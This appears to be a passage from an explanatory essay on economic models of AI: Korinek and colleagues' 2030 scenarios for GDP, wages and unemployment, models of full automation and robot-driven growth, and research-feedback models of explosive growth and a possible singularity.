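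The scenarios are hard to tell apart at first. At the start of 2027, the TFP formula gives a total gain from AI of 0.3 percent in the modest scenario, 0.4 percent in the substantial one and 0.8 percent in the extreme one. Economists' estimates of how much the data center boom has raised GDP already differ by about as much. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, and Korinek and colleagues conclude that current data don't rule out any of the scenarios. The small effects of AI so far could mean that it will remain a modest technology or that a much larger change is just beginning.

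In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anton Korinek said that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. Other economic shocks could hide the early signs in GDP. Differences in the inputs should be easier to see, because at the start of 2028 AI does more than three times as many tasks in the extreme scenario as in the modest one.

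### Why output rises by more than productivity

The table shows the results for the start of 2030. Growth is for the twelve months before that date.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| TFP compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
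| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because automation also increases the capital stock. Suppose a firm pays people $100 to review contracts, and AI can do the same reviews for $99. The saving is only $1, so TFP hardly changes. But the firm now spends $99 on computing, and investors pay for the machines. If the reviewers find other jobs that pay as well, the economy still gets the reviews, plus about $100 of additional output. Most of that gain is a return on the new machines, so it counts as growth from added capital.

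In the substantial scenario, higher TFP raises GDP by about 3 percent and the larger capital stock raises it by more than 5 percent, while higher unemployment lowers it by about half a percent. In the extreme scenario, TFP raises GDP by about 13 percent and capital raises it by about 24 percent, while unemployment lowers it by 5 percent.

New human tasks lower GDP in the model because they move work from machines back to people, which reduces the demand for capital. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new human tasks, and this raises its growth rate. The model leaves out any value that new tasks may have in themselves.

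### How much capital investors would supply

The extra output depends on investors providing enough capital. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of capital supply of 3, so the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting it. This is half of a published long-run estimate, but it still implies more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would produce. They chose it because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

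The next table shows how the results for 2030 change with this elasticity. If it is infinite, investors supply any amount of capital at today's return.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP compared with no AI | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Substantial: average wage compared with no AI | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Extreme: GDP compared with no AI | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
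| Extreme: average wage compared with no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |

When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and so receive more of the productivity gain. If the price of capital rises enough, wages fall below what they would have been without AI. In the extreme scenario with an elasticity of 1, average wages in 2030 are lower than today.

The extreme scenario requires about $66 trillion of extra capital, nearly all of it built in three and a half years. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive page that accompanies the paper, puts 2030 GDP in that scenario at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. The model sets the capital stock without AI at 3.5 times GDP, or about $117 trillion, and the extreme scenario needs 56 percent more.

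Less capital would be enough if most of it were AI equipment. A dollar of ordinary capital has to earn 11.5 cents a year in the model, while Wachter and Wachter put the figure for AI equipment at 40 cents because it wears out quickly. About $19 trillion of AI equipment would therefore earn the same income. The five large technology firms in their study are expected to spend about $1.8 trillion in 2026 and 2027 combined, including on things other than AI. By the same calculation, the substantial scenario needs less than $5 trillion of AI equipment, which looks achievable if spending keeps growing.

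The extreme scenario's growth is therefore harder to believe than its productivity gain. If investors supplied no additional capital and the rest of the scenario stayed the same, AI could raise GDP by at most about 13 percent by 2030.

### What happens to workers

In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers. The other 38 percent work in jobs such as construction, transport and food preparation. As output grows, firms need more of these workers because AI does not make their tasks cheaper. Some cognitive workers therefore have to change occupation.

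Moving between the two groups takes time. In normal times, only about one in seven unemployed people who find a job switches groups. Korinek and colleagues assume that switching gets harder as AI displaces more people at once. In the extreme scenario, looking for work in the other group is about a quarter as effective as in normal times.

By 2030, cognitive employment in that scenario is 21.5 percent lower than in mid-2026, and 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent. Cognitive wages are almost the same as they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 5.9 percent higher.

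The split between lower wages and unemployment depends on how quickly wages adjust. In the main version of the model, the cognitive wage moves halfway each year toward the level at which everyone would have a job. The paper also tests faster and slower adjustment in the extreme scenario.

| How quickly the wage gap closes | Cognitive wage compared with no AI | Cognitive unemployment | GDP compared with no AI |
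|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2% | 2.6% | +36.6% |
| Half in one year | −11.5% | 17.9% | +32.4% |
| Half in about seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% | +29.2% |

GDP changes much less than wages or unemployment do, so this assumption has little effect on whether growth is very fast, although it matters a great deal to the workers.

Total labor income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because labor's share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third. Nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off after this transfer. No country has made transfers on that scale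 in response to a new technology.

According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed the paper doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Whether they shrink depends partly on the elasticity of substitution. At the model's value of 0.5, demand for an assisted task grows by less than its cost falls, so the task needs fewer workers. At a value above 1, demand would grow enough for the task to need more workers. Automated tasks need no workers, however much demand for them grows.

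### What the public's expectations imply

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for the paper in August 2026. It asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, which ranged from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The other questions covered how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone and how long displaced workers would need to find a job in a new occupation.

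Korinek and colleagues converted each person's answers into inputs and ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI in 2030 and growth of 5.3 percent. The middle half of respondents gave answers that imply a GDP gain of 3 to 19 percent. About a tenth held views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic.

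These people did not forecast growth themselves. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked members of the public for growth forecasts, and the median was only 2.5 percent a year. Either people don't connect their views about AI to the whole economy, or those views lead to larger effects in the model than people would expect.

The result also depends on how the question about AI's abilities is worded. Answers about the list of eight tasks imply that the typical cognitive worker expects AI to be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own jobs, these workers said AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27 percent of their hours. Using that answer for all cognitive work would put *m* at about 17 percent, below even the modest scenario. With the survey's median answers for use and time saved, the TFP gain would be about 1.8 percent instead of 4.6 percent.

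### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is robots. In the model, AI never takes over physical work, so it can do at most 62 percent of human tasks. Korinek and colleagues say they stop at 2030 mainly for this reason, because they think that after then it would be less reasonable to assume that capable robots don't exist.

The model also leaves out falling demand. If people who lose their jobs spend less, other firms sell less and may lay off workers too. This would matter most in the extreme scenario, in which 12 percent of workers are unemployed. The model excludes government responses and financial crises as well, although a fall in AI investment could cause a crisis. These omissions probably lead the model to overstate growth in the faster scenarios.

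Other omissions lower the model's estimates of growth. In the model, machines already in use before 2024 do not improve, and faster research adds little to output by 2030. Anthropic reports that more than one reviewer thought the paper underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some reviewers regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one falls short of what is already visible in the data.

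Growth could not stay at the extreme scenario's rate for long if AI remained limited to cognitive work. If the scenario's curves continued past 2030, the annual increase in AI's share of tasks would fall from 13 percentage points in 2029 to 12 in 2030 and 9 in 2031, because AI would already be able to do most cognitive work.

The paper's equations also give the maximum gain. If AI automated all cognitive work at the extreme scenario's cost saving, and every displaced worker found another job, GDP would be about 2.4 times what it would be without AI. If AI did all that work for free, GDP would be about 5.7 times as large, with roughly four and a half times as much capital. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would reach even that larger gain in less than seven years. Sustaining such growth for longer would require machines that can also do the physical work.

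## Growth when machines can replace workers

If machines could do both physical and cognitive work, an economy could add workers by building more machines. Its growth rate would then depend mainly on how quickly machines could produce more machines.

Economists usually start from the Solow model, named after Robert Solow, in which output depends on capital, labor and technology. Each year people save part of output and turn it into new capital, while some of the old capital wears out:

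growth of capital = saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation rate

Suppose people save 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and capital is worth 3.5 years of output, roughly as in the United States today. Capital then grows by 0.25 ÷ 3.5 − 0.05, or 2.1 percent a year.

This growth eventually stops if the number of workers and the technology stay the same. If capital receives 40 percent of income, doubling the machines raises output by only 32 percent, because the same workers have to run all of them. Output per machine keeps falling until saving is just enough to replace the machines that wear out. In this example, that happens when output has risen by 27 percent.

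Korinek (2024) explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that land was the limiting input before the Industrial Revolution, and population growth kept most people near subsistence. Labor then became the scarce input, and output in advanced countries grew about 20-fold. In the simplest version of full automation, neither land nor labor limits growth.

### What full automation does to the growth rate

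In that version, output is proportional to capital:

output = *A* × capital

growth = saving rate × *A* − depreciation rate

Trammell and Korinek describe *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If capital is worth two years of output, *A* is 0.5.

Full automation does not guarantee fast growth. If capital were still worth 3.5 years of output, the economy would grow by 2.1 percent a year, as before, but that growth would now continue indefinitely. If capital were worth only one year of output, the economy would grow by 20 percent a year. The table also shows the effect of more saving and of machines that wear out faster.

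| Capital, in years of output | Saving 25%, depreciation 5% | Saving 50%, depreciation 5% | Saving 25%, depreciation 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2% | 9% | Shrinks |
| 2 | 7.5% | 20% | Shrinks |
| 1 | 20% | 45% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 95% | 25% |

With a saving rate of 25 percent and a depreciation rate of 5 percent, explosive growth requires machines that produce output worth as much as they cost in less than nine months. The last column uses the rate at which AI equipment wears out. An economy made up entirely of such equipment would have to replace a quarter of its machines each year to stay the same size.

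### How cheap an artificial worker would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how little an AI worker would have to cost for the economy to grow by 30 percent a year. Ignoring depreciation, they find:

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. A 2023 estimate put the cost of computer hardware that could match the human brain's computation at about the same amount. If a third of the machines or slightly less wore out each year, the economy would need a saving rate of about 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

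The $15,000 per worker covers the cost of thinking but doesn't include a robot body. In this model, growth before depreciation is proportional to the cost per worker raised to the power −0.7. Adding a $30,000 robot would therefore reduce growth from 30 to about 14 percent, and adding a $100,000 industrial robot would reduce it to about 7 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that mass production could make robots much cheaper.

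The first robots could pay for themselves very quickly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, and so would recover its cost in six weeks. But this payback time depends on today's wages. As robots multiplied, the value of an hour's work would fall, and each robot would also need tools, energy and a place to work. The economy would therefore take much longer than six weeks to double.

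### Hanson's model of a sudden change

An early model by the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, shows how growth could stay ordinary for a long time and then rise sharply. At first, computers complement human work, so better computers raise wages. Investors build machine workers only once they become cheaper than people, and then build as many as they can profitably use.

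Hanson's production equation is:

output = technology × labor^0.25 × ordinary capital^0.5 × computers^0.02

The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. Population grows by 1.5 percent a year, technology improves by 1 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7 percent a year. Before machines replace workers, growth is:

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 4.3 percent

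Afterward, machines take over labor's exponent of 0.25, so falling computer prices affect a much larger part of production:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.77) = 45 percent

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people keep a fifth of labor's original role, perhaps because customers prefer human service, output doubles every 27 months.

Almost all of the acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If prices halved every four years, the second equation would give 25 percent growth. If they stopped falling, growth would be 4.3 percent, the same as before automation. The model is this sensitive to prices because Hanson deliberately assumes strong diminishing returns to adding more of every input. Without that assumption, building more machines could sustain fast growth even at constant prices.

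In a version of the model with many types of job, machines take over gradually, starting with the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. The change can still be quick. In one example, the share of job types done by machines rises from 25 to 75 percent in four years.

Hanson also cited an earlier projection based on the long history of world growth. Its median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened. Hanson had warned that the projection was very uncertain.

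Trammell and Korinek add that machine workers could become profitable even if their price never fell. Ordinary growth raises wages, so a machine that is too expensive today could eventually cost less than a person. This is a reason to expect full automation at some point, if it is technically possible, but not by any particular date.

### Full automation in 20 years or 5

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the transition in more detail. They rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret mainly as the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. How fast machines replace people depends on how many tasks lie at each level of complexity.

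| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never disappear | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Disappear within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Disappear within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

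Output grows by about 2 percent a year in the first scenario and eventually by 18 percent in the two AGI scenarios. The 18 percent growth depends on people saving far more than they do now. In the simulations, capital is worth about two years of output after full automation, and 10 percent of it wears out each year. Growth of 18 percent therefore requires people to save 56 percent of output. If they saved 25 percent, output would grow by only 2.5 percent a year.

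In Korinek and Suh's model, the saving rate is high because households save more when the return on capital is high. Actual households might respond less strongly, but companies could also reinvest most of their profits. Full automation makes fast growth possible in this model, but it happens only if enough of the output goes into new machines.

Automation adds much less to output if nobody builds more machines. The simulations start with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks. If machines could suddenly do every task but their number stayed the same, output would rise by only 31 percent. People could work alongside the machines on any task, but the number of people and machines would still limit the total amount of work.

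This also explains why wages can collapse before machines can do every task. With the starting amount of capital, once machines can do about 82 percent of tasks, too few human-only tasks remain to employ everyone. Some people then have to compete directly with machines, and wages fall to what a machine earns, which is about 36 percent of the starting wage in the calibration. Trammell and Korinek caution that the size of this fall is uncertain, because models that fit today's data equally well can imply very different wages after full automation.

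Adding capital can keep wages rising if some human tasks always remain. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Faster automation slows wage growth, and above 18 percent a year wages collapse, because investors can't build machines quickly enough to keep labor scarce. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the historical rate was 1.7 percent a year.

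### What happens in the long run

Trammell and Korinek compare several versions of an economy with automated production. They conclude that growth would probably rise sharply in all of them, but that wages could go up or down. The table shows the case where technology keeps improving.

| What machines can replace | Growth | Labor's share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, closely but imperfectly | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Rise ever faster |
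| Workers, perfectly | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Workers who make machines, while consumer goods still need people | Keeps accelerating | No clear change | Rise ever faster |
| Workers, closely but imperfectly, with limited natural resources | Rises to a higher steady rate | Falls to zero | Could rise or fall |
| Workers, perfectly, with limited natural resources | Rises to a higher steady rate | Falls to zero | Fall toward zero |

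Wages can rise while labor's share falls toward zero, because a tiny share of an enormous output can still be large. The third row is a special case in which machines reproduce without human help but people keep a fixed share of the income from consumer goods. This requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 in making those goods, so the case shows that fast growth with a stable labor share is possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

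### Land, energy and materials

People can build more machines but not more land. Korinek and Suh add a fixed natural resource that receives 10 percent of income. In this version, technology improves only through automation. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25 years. The economy eventually stops growing because the fixed resource is spread across more and more machines.

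Trammell and Korinek get a much higher long-run growth rate by letting technology improve:

long-run growth = technology growth ÷ natural resources' share of income

Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income today. If their share were 5 percent, technology growth of 1 percent a year would support total growth of 20 percent a year.

Reaching that rate could take a long time. Suppose capital is worth 3.5 years of output after full automation, saving is 25 percent of output, and capital depreciates by 5 percent a year. Solving the equations forward shows that growth would take about a century to reach even 10 percent. If automation instead reduces the value of capital to one year of output, growth is 20 percent from the start. The cost of machines therefore matters much more over the first few decades than the fixed supply of land.

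Natural resources would limit growth if machines could not easily do without them, and growth would eventually depend on using them more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is far off. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use energy, and common rock contains low concentrations of the metals that electronics need.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, also expects most materials to last through a large expansion. Mining is about 1 percent of American output, so even a large rise in mining costs would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

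Some materials that make up a small share of spending today may still be hard to replace in a shortage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both as prices rose, but gold is important in electronics.

### The time it takes to build factories and robots

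Binder's one-year doubling time comes from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list their equipment and buildings. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace human labor, then calculates how quickly the whole system could produce a copy of itself. With construction delays included, the system still doubles in well under two years.

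This is a maximum for an economy that uses its output to expand. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce. Binder finds that the automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half of its output. If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, an economy that reinvested a quarter would double about every 40 months, or grow by 23 percent a year.

The calculation measures physical output because prices would change too much for GDP to be reliable. It also assumes no new technology. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, more intensive use of factories and cheaper, shorter-lived equipment reduce the central estimate to between four and eight months.

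Construction delays matter more when growth is fast, because a factory ordered today opens in a much larger economy. In the simple model, a two-year wait between paying for a machine and using it reduces growth from 20 to 14 percent if capital is worth one year of output, and from 45 to 25 percent if it is worth half a year.

One slow industry can also limit all the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* caps total growth using each industry's payback time, which is how long its capital takes to earn back its cost. If a power plant took two years to pay for itself, the electricity industry could expand by at most 50 percent a year from its own earnings, and an economy that needed electricity in fixed proportion to its output could not keep growing faster than that.

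Even a very fast-growing automated sector would start small. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models a sector that reinvests everything it produces and also receives a fixed share of GDP each year as new investment. If reinvestment alone doubled the sector every year and new investment added 1 percent of GDP a year, the sector would be only about 7 percent as large as the rest of the economy after three years and would take almost seven years to match it. With new investment of 5 percent of GDP a year, it would take a little over four years.

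In Binder's simulation of the transition, total output similarly takes several years to double. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. At first, investors compete for machine tools and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods rise and factories may hire more people before they need fewer.

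If robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, workers could move from those tasks to the rest. Binder estimates that output could then grow 20-fold before labor ran short, as long as people could do the remaining tasks well.

### Why the last tasks may take longest

The remaining tasks could also be the slowest to automate. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) study AI that learns from records of people and machines at work. Doing a task produces data, which makes machines better at that task. But each additional record improves them less than the last, and each doubling of the data takes longer than the one before.

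If the total amount of capital stays fixed, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks according to a power law:

human share of tasks ∝ time^(−*η*/(1−*η*))

Here *η* measures how much more productive machines become with more data. At the paper's illustrative value of 0.2, the share of tasks people do is proportional to time^(−0.25), so it halves each time the total elapsed time grows 16-fold. If people still did 5 percent of tasks after five years, they would do 2.5 percent after 80 years. In the paper's example, the slowdown becomes noticeable once machines do about 95 percent of tasks.

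This is much slower than the steady percentage decline in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. Data from related tasks can help machines learn, but it does not change the long-run pattern in the simulations. Such data can also concentrate early automation in a few industries, because machines get better at the work they already do, which attracts even more capital to those industries.

The result changes when investors can add capital. Data makes machines more productive, investors put the extra output into more machines, and the work of those machines produces more data. Farboodi and colleagues show that output can then become infinite at a finite date, even if data has steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. They prove this for an economy where all tasks are equally suited to machines, and they find that wages stagnate.

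The slowdown therefore matters most in the first years, when companies may be unable to get enough chips or equipment. Once they can build machines quickly, a shortage of data alone does not prevent explosive growth in this model.

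## Growth when AI does research

Machines that could do any job could also do research, so an economy could build better machines as well as more of them. How much this speeds up growth depends on two opposing forces. AI could multiply the number of researchers, but new ideas tend to get harder to find.

### Why steady growth needs more and more research

Economists describe research with an equation for new ideas:

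new ideas per year = *ν* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

*R* is research input, such as the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and *ν* (nu) is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries in a year, and if they duplicate one another's work, *λ* is lower. The exponent *φ* (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if researchers find the easy ideas first. (Jones and Tonetti's capital Φ is a different number, which measures the strength of a whole feedback loop.)

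Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

growth of *A* = *ν* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(*φ*−1)

If *φ* is below 1, the last term shrinks as technology advances, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. To keep growth steady, research input has to keep growing:

growth of *A* = [*λ* ÷ (1 − *φ*)] × growth of *R*

Models with this property are called semi-endogenous growth models. Korinek and colleagues use one in their scenarios for 2030. They set *λ* at 1 and *φ* at −2.1, an estimate for the economy's TFP from earlier research by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. TFP growth of 1 percent a year then requires research effort to grow by 3.1 percent a year, which is close to its actual growth since the Second World War. At that rate, research effort doubles every 22 years. If it stopped growing, TFP growth would fall by half in about 32 years.

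Research also gets more expensive as researchers' wages rise. In the model, research spending has to grow by 4.8 percent a year while GDP grows by 2 percent, so its share of GDP rises from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030. If this continued, research would take up all of GDP in about 120 years. Growth would have to slow well before then, unless something other than people could do the research.

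### When the number of researchers grows with technology

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. If *A* is the efficiency of the software, doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research input is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes:

growth of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ*+*φ*−1)

If *λ* + *φ* is 1, technology grows at a constant rate. If the sum is below 1, growth slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising, because ideas get harder to find at a faster rate. If it is above 1, growth is superexponential. At 1.5, for example, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 41 percent.

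If *φ* is below 1, the condition *λ* + *φ* > 1 is the same as *λ* ÷ (1 − *φ*) > 1. It requires that doubling research input eventually more than doubles the level of technology.

When the condition holds, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time that the previous one took, and technology in the equation becomes infinite after:

years to infinity = 1 ÷ [(*λ* + *φ* − 1) × starting growth rate]

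| *λ* + *φ* | Technology starts by growing 2% a year | 10% a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never (growth slows) | Never | Never |
| 1 | Never (growth is constant) | Never | Never |
| 1.1 | 500 years | 100 years | 9 years |
| 1.5 | 100 years | 20 years | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 50 years | 10 years | 11 months |

AI software has improved at about the rate in the last column. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. This speed is why many forecasts of an explosion start with software. Technology in general improves far more slowly, and its estimated exponents add up to −1.1, so AI researchers working only on general technology would not set off an explosion in this equation.

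The equation must stop being true by the date at which it predicts infinite growth. On the path that starts at 2 percent growth with *λ* + *φ* at 1.5, technology reaches 4 times its starting level after 50 years and grows by 4 percent a year. After 90 years, it is at 100 times that level and grows by 20 percent a year. After 99 years, it is at 10,000 times and grows by 200 percent a year. Nearly all of the acceleration happens at levels of technology far beyond any that economists have observed, where the exponents might not stay the same. The equation also leaves out the time it takes to run an experiment or build a chip factory. It can show that growth would accelerate until some such limit took over, but not when.

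### Software, chips and the rest of the economy

In 1966, the mathematician Irving Good wrote that an "ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines," leading to an "intelligence explosion." In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones expressed this idea in a single equation, with one number for how strongly AI capability affects the rate of further improvement.

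Davidson and colleagues replace the single equation with a model of several linked areas of research. Software and chips both determine how much work AI can do, but they improve for different reasons and at different speeds. The world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, mostly because companies have bought more chips. Researchers have also made chips and algorithms more efficient.

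| Research sector | What it improves | How this helps the other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The algorithms that train and run AI | The same chips can run more or better AI workers |
| Hardware | Chips | The same money buys more computing power |
| General technology | Productivity in the rest of the economy | More output is available to pay for chips and research |

Ideas get harder to find in each sector, as in the standard equation. AI does a certain share of the tasks in each one and in the production of ordinary goods and services, and people do the rest. Davidson and colleagues combine the two kinds of work in Cobb-Douglas form, which means an elasticity of substitution of 1:

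research input = people^(1−*f*) × AI workers^*f*

Here *f* is the share of tasks that AI does. If *f* is 20 percent, doubling the number of AI workers raises research input by 15 percent. If *f* is 100 percent, doubling them doubles research input.

AI workers can then increase their own number in two ways. In the technological feedback loop, they improve software and chips, which lets the economy run more AI workers. In the economic feedback loop, they raise total output, and some of the extra output is spent on more chips and research. Without AI, this economy has only the ordinary loop, in which machines raise output and some of that output is invested in more machines, and this loop weakens over time.

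Growth explodes if the feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. According to Davidson and colleagues, this means that every dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

The loops can pass this test together even if none of them could alone. Suppose that 1 percent more AI labor improves software enough to add another 0.8 percent. Suppose it also improves chips enough to add 0.15 percent, and raises output enough to pay for another 0.1 percent. The software loop alone would fade, since each round would be only 80 percent as large as the last. Together the three effects add 1.05 percent, so each round is larger than the one before. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

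### How much automation an explosion would take

In the full model, the result depends on the labor share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Davidson and colleagues take the first from current data and the second from published estimates. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, they find that growth becomes superexponential, which they call explosive, once that share reaches 13 percent.

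Using AI to automate a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production. Returns to research have diminished much more slowly in chip design than in other fields, so extra research on chips achieves more.

Growth rises slowly with the share of tasks automated at first, then steeply as that share approaches 13 percent. Automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating 13 percent makes growth explode. Any feedback loop behaves in roughly this way. If each round is half as large as the last, the rounds add up to twice the first one, but if each is 90 percent as large, they add up to ten times the first.

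The 13 percent threshold is low compared with what some forecasters expect. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, AI automates 9 percent of human tasks by 2030 and helps people with another 3 percent. In their extreme scenario, automation passes 13 percent during 2028. But all of those tasks are cognitive, while the threshold is based on AI doing an equal share of the work in every sector, including factories.

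Past automation is a reason to doubt that the true threshold is so low. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private businesses have automated another 13 percent of their remaining human tasks roughly every eight years since 1950, yet growth did not explode. The comparison is imperfect because most of those machines could not do research and did not improve as quickly as AI. Still, it suggests that something in the economy weakens the effect of automation. The most obvious candidate is weak links, which Cobb-Douglas production leaves out.

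### A singularity within six years

In the paper's simple simulation, which matches recent trends in AI progress, output reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. Economists call this a singularity. The six years start when AI takes over this work, so the result does not give a calendar date.

Full automation of software research accounts for most of the effect in this example because it removes people from the fastest loop. The 5 percent automation elsewhere is well below the 13 percent threshold, but it supports an already strong software loop with better chips and more money for computing.

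Davidson and colleagues call the simulation an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation. They caution that if the loops are only just strong enough for an explosion, the singularity could be many decades away.

In the one-equation version, the time to infinity can be sensitive to the value of *λ* + *φ*. The table gives this time for values just above 1, assuming technology starts by improving threefold a year, as AI software has.

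| *λ* + *φ* | Years to infinity |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 91 |
| 1.05 | 18 |
| 1.15 | 6 |
| 1.3 | 3 |

Lowering the parameter from 1.15 to 1.01 delays the singularity by 85 years, and a slightly larger reduction prevents it. A decade or so of data on algorithms is probably too little to estimate the returns to research that precisely. The equation is only a stand-in for the full model, but any model near its threshold has the same problem. A result of six years is therefore better evidence that an explosion could be fast than that it would take about six years.

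Progress can be fast even on a path that takes a long time to reach infinity. On the 91-year path, software improves at least threefold every year, but its growth rate takes a long time to rise much further.

### What weak links do to the loop

With Cobb-Douglas production, a 1 percent increase in the number of AI workers raises research input by *f* percent, however many there already are. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, as most evidence on tasks suggests, this percentage gain shrinks as AI workers become plentiful.

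Suppose AI does a fifth of research tasks, measured by cost, and the elasticity is 0.5. At first, 1 percent more AI workers raises research input by 0.2 percent. Once there are ten times as many AI workers, 1 percent more raises it by only 0.02 percent, because the tasks people still do hold research back. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening." It is the main reason growth accelerates so much more slowly in Jones and Tonetti's model.

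Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important and that neither the 13 percent threshold nor the six-year simulation includes them. They also show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

The required pace of automation can be very fast. If the number of AI workers triples every year, the elasticity is 0.5 and human researchers can move to whatever tasks remain, then AI has to take over about 42 percent of the remaining tasks each year to keep the loop from weakening, which is about 25 times the historical rate in private business. Barak's fast case of 75 percent a year would be enough, but his slower case of 9 percent would not.

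AI research could still be an exception. It is mostly computer work, so AI may take it over much faster than the economy as a whole. If software research had no essential tasks left for people, human speed could no longer limit it. Other limits would remain, such as the physical constraints on building computing power that Davidson and colleagues mention. The software loop would also have to be strong enough on its own, or get enough help from sectors that automate more slowly.

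### A similar equation with almost no effect

Korinek also co-wrote the scenarios for 2030, which use the same equation for new ideas. In those scenarios, faster research adds very little.

| Compared with no AI, at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research input | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Yearly growth of ideas (1.67% without AI) | 1.69% | 1.76% | 2.02% |
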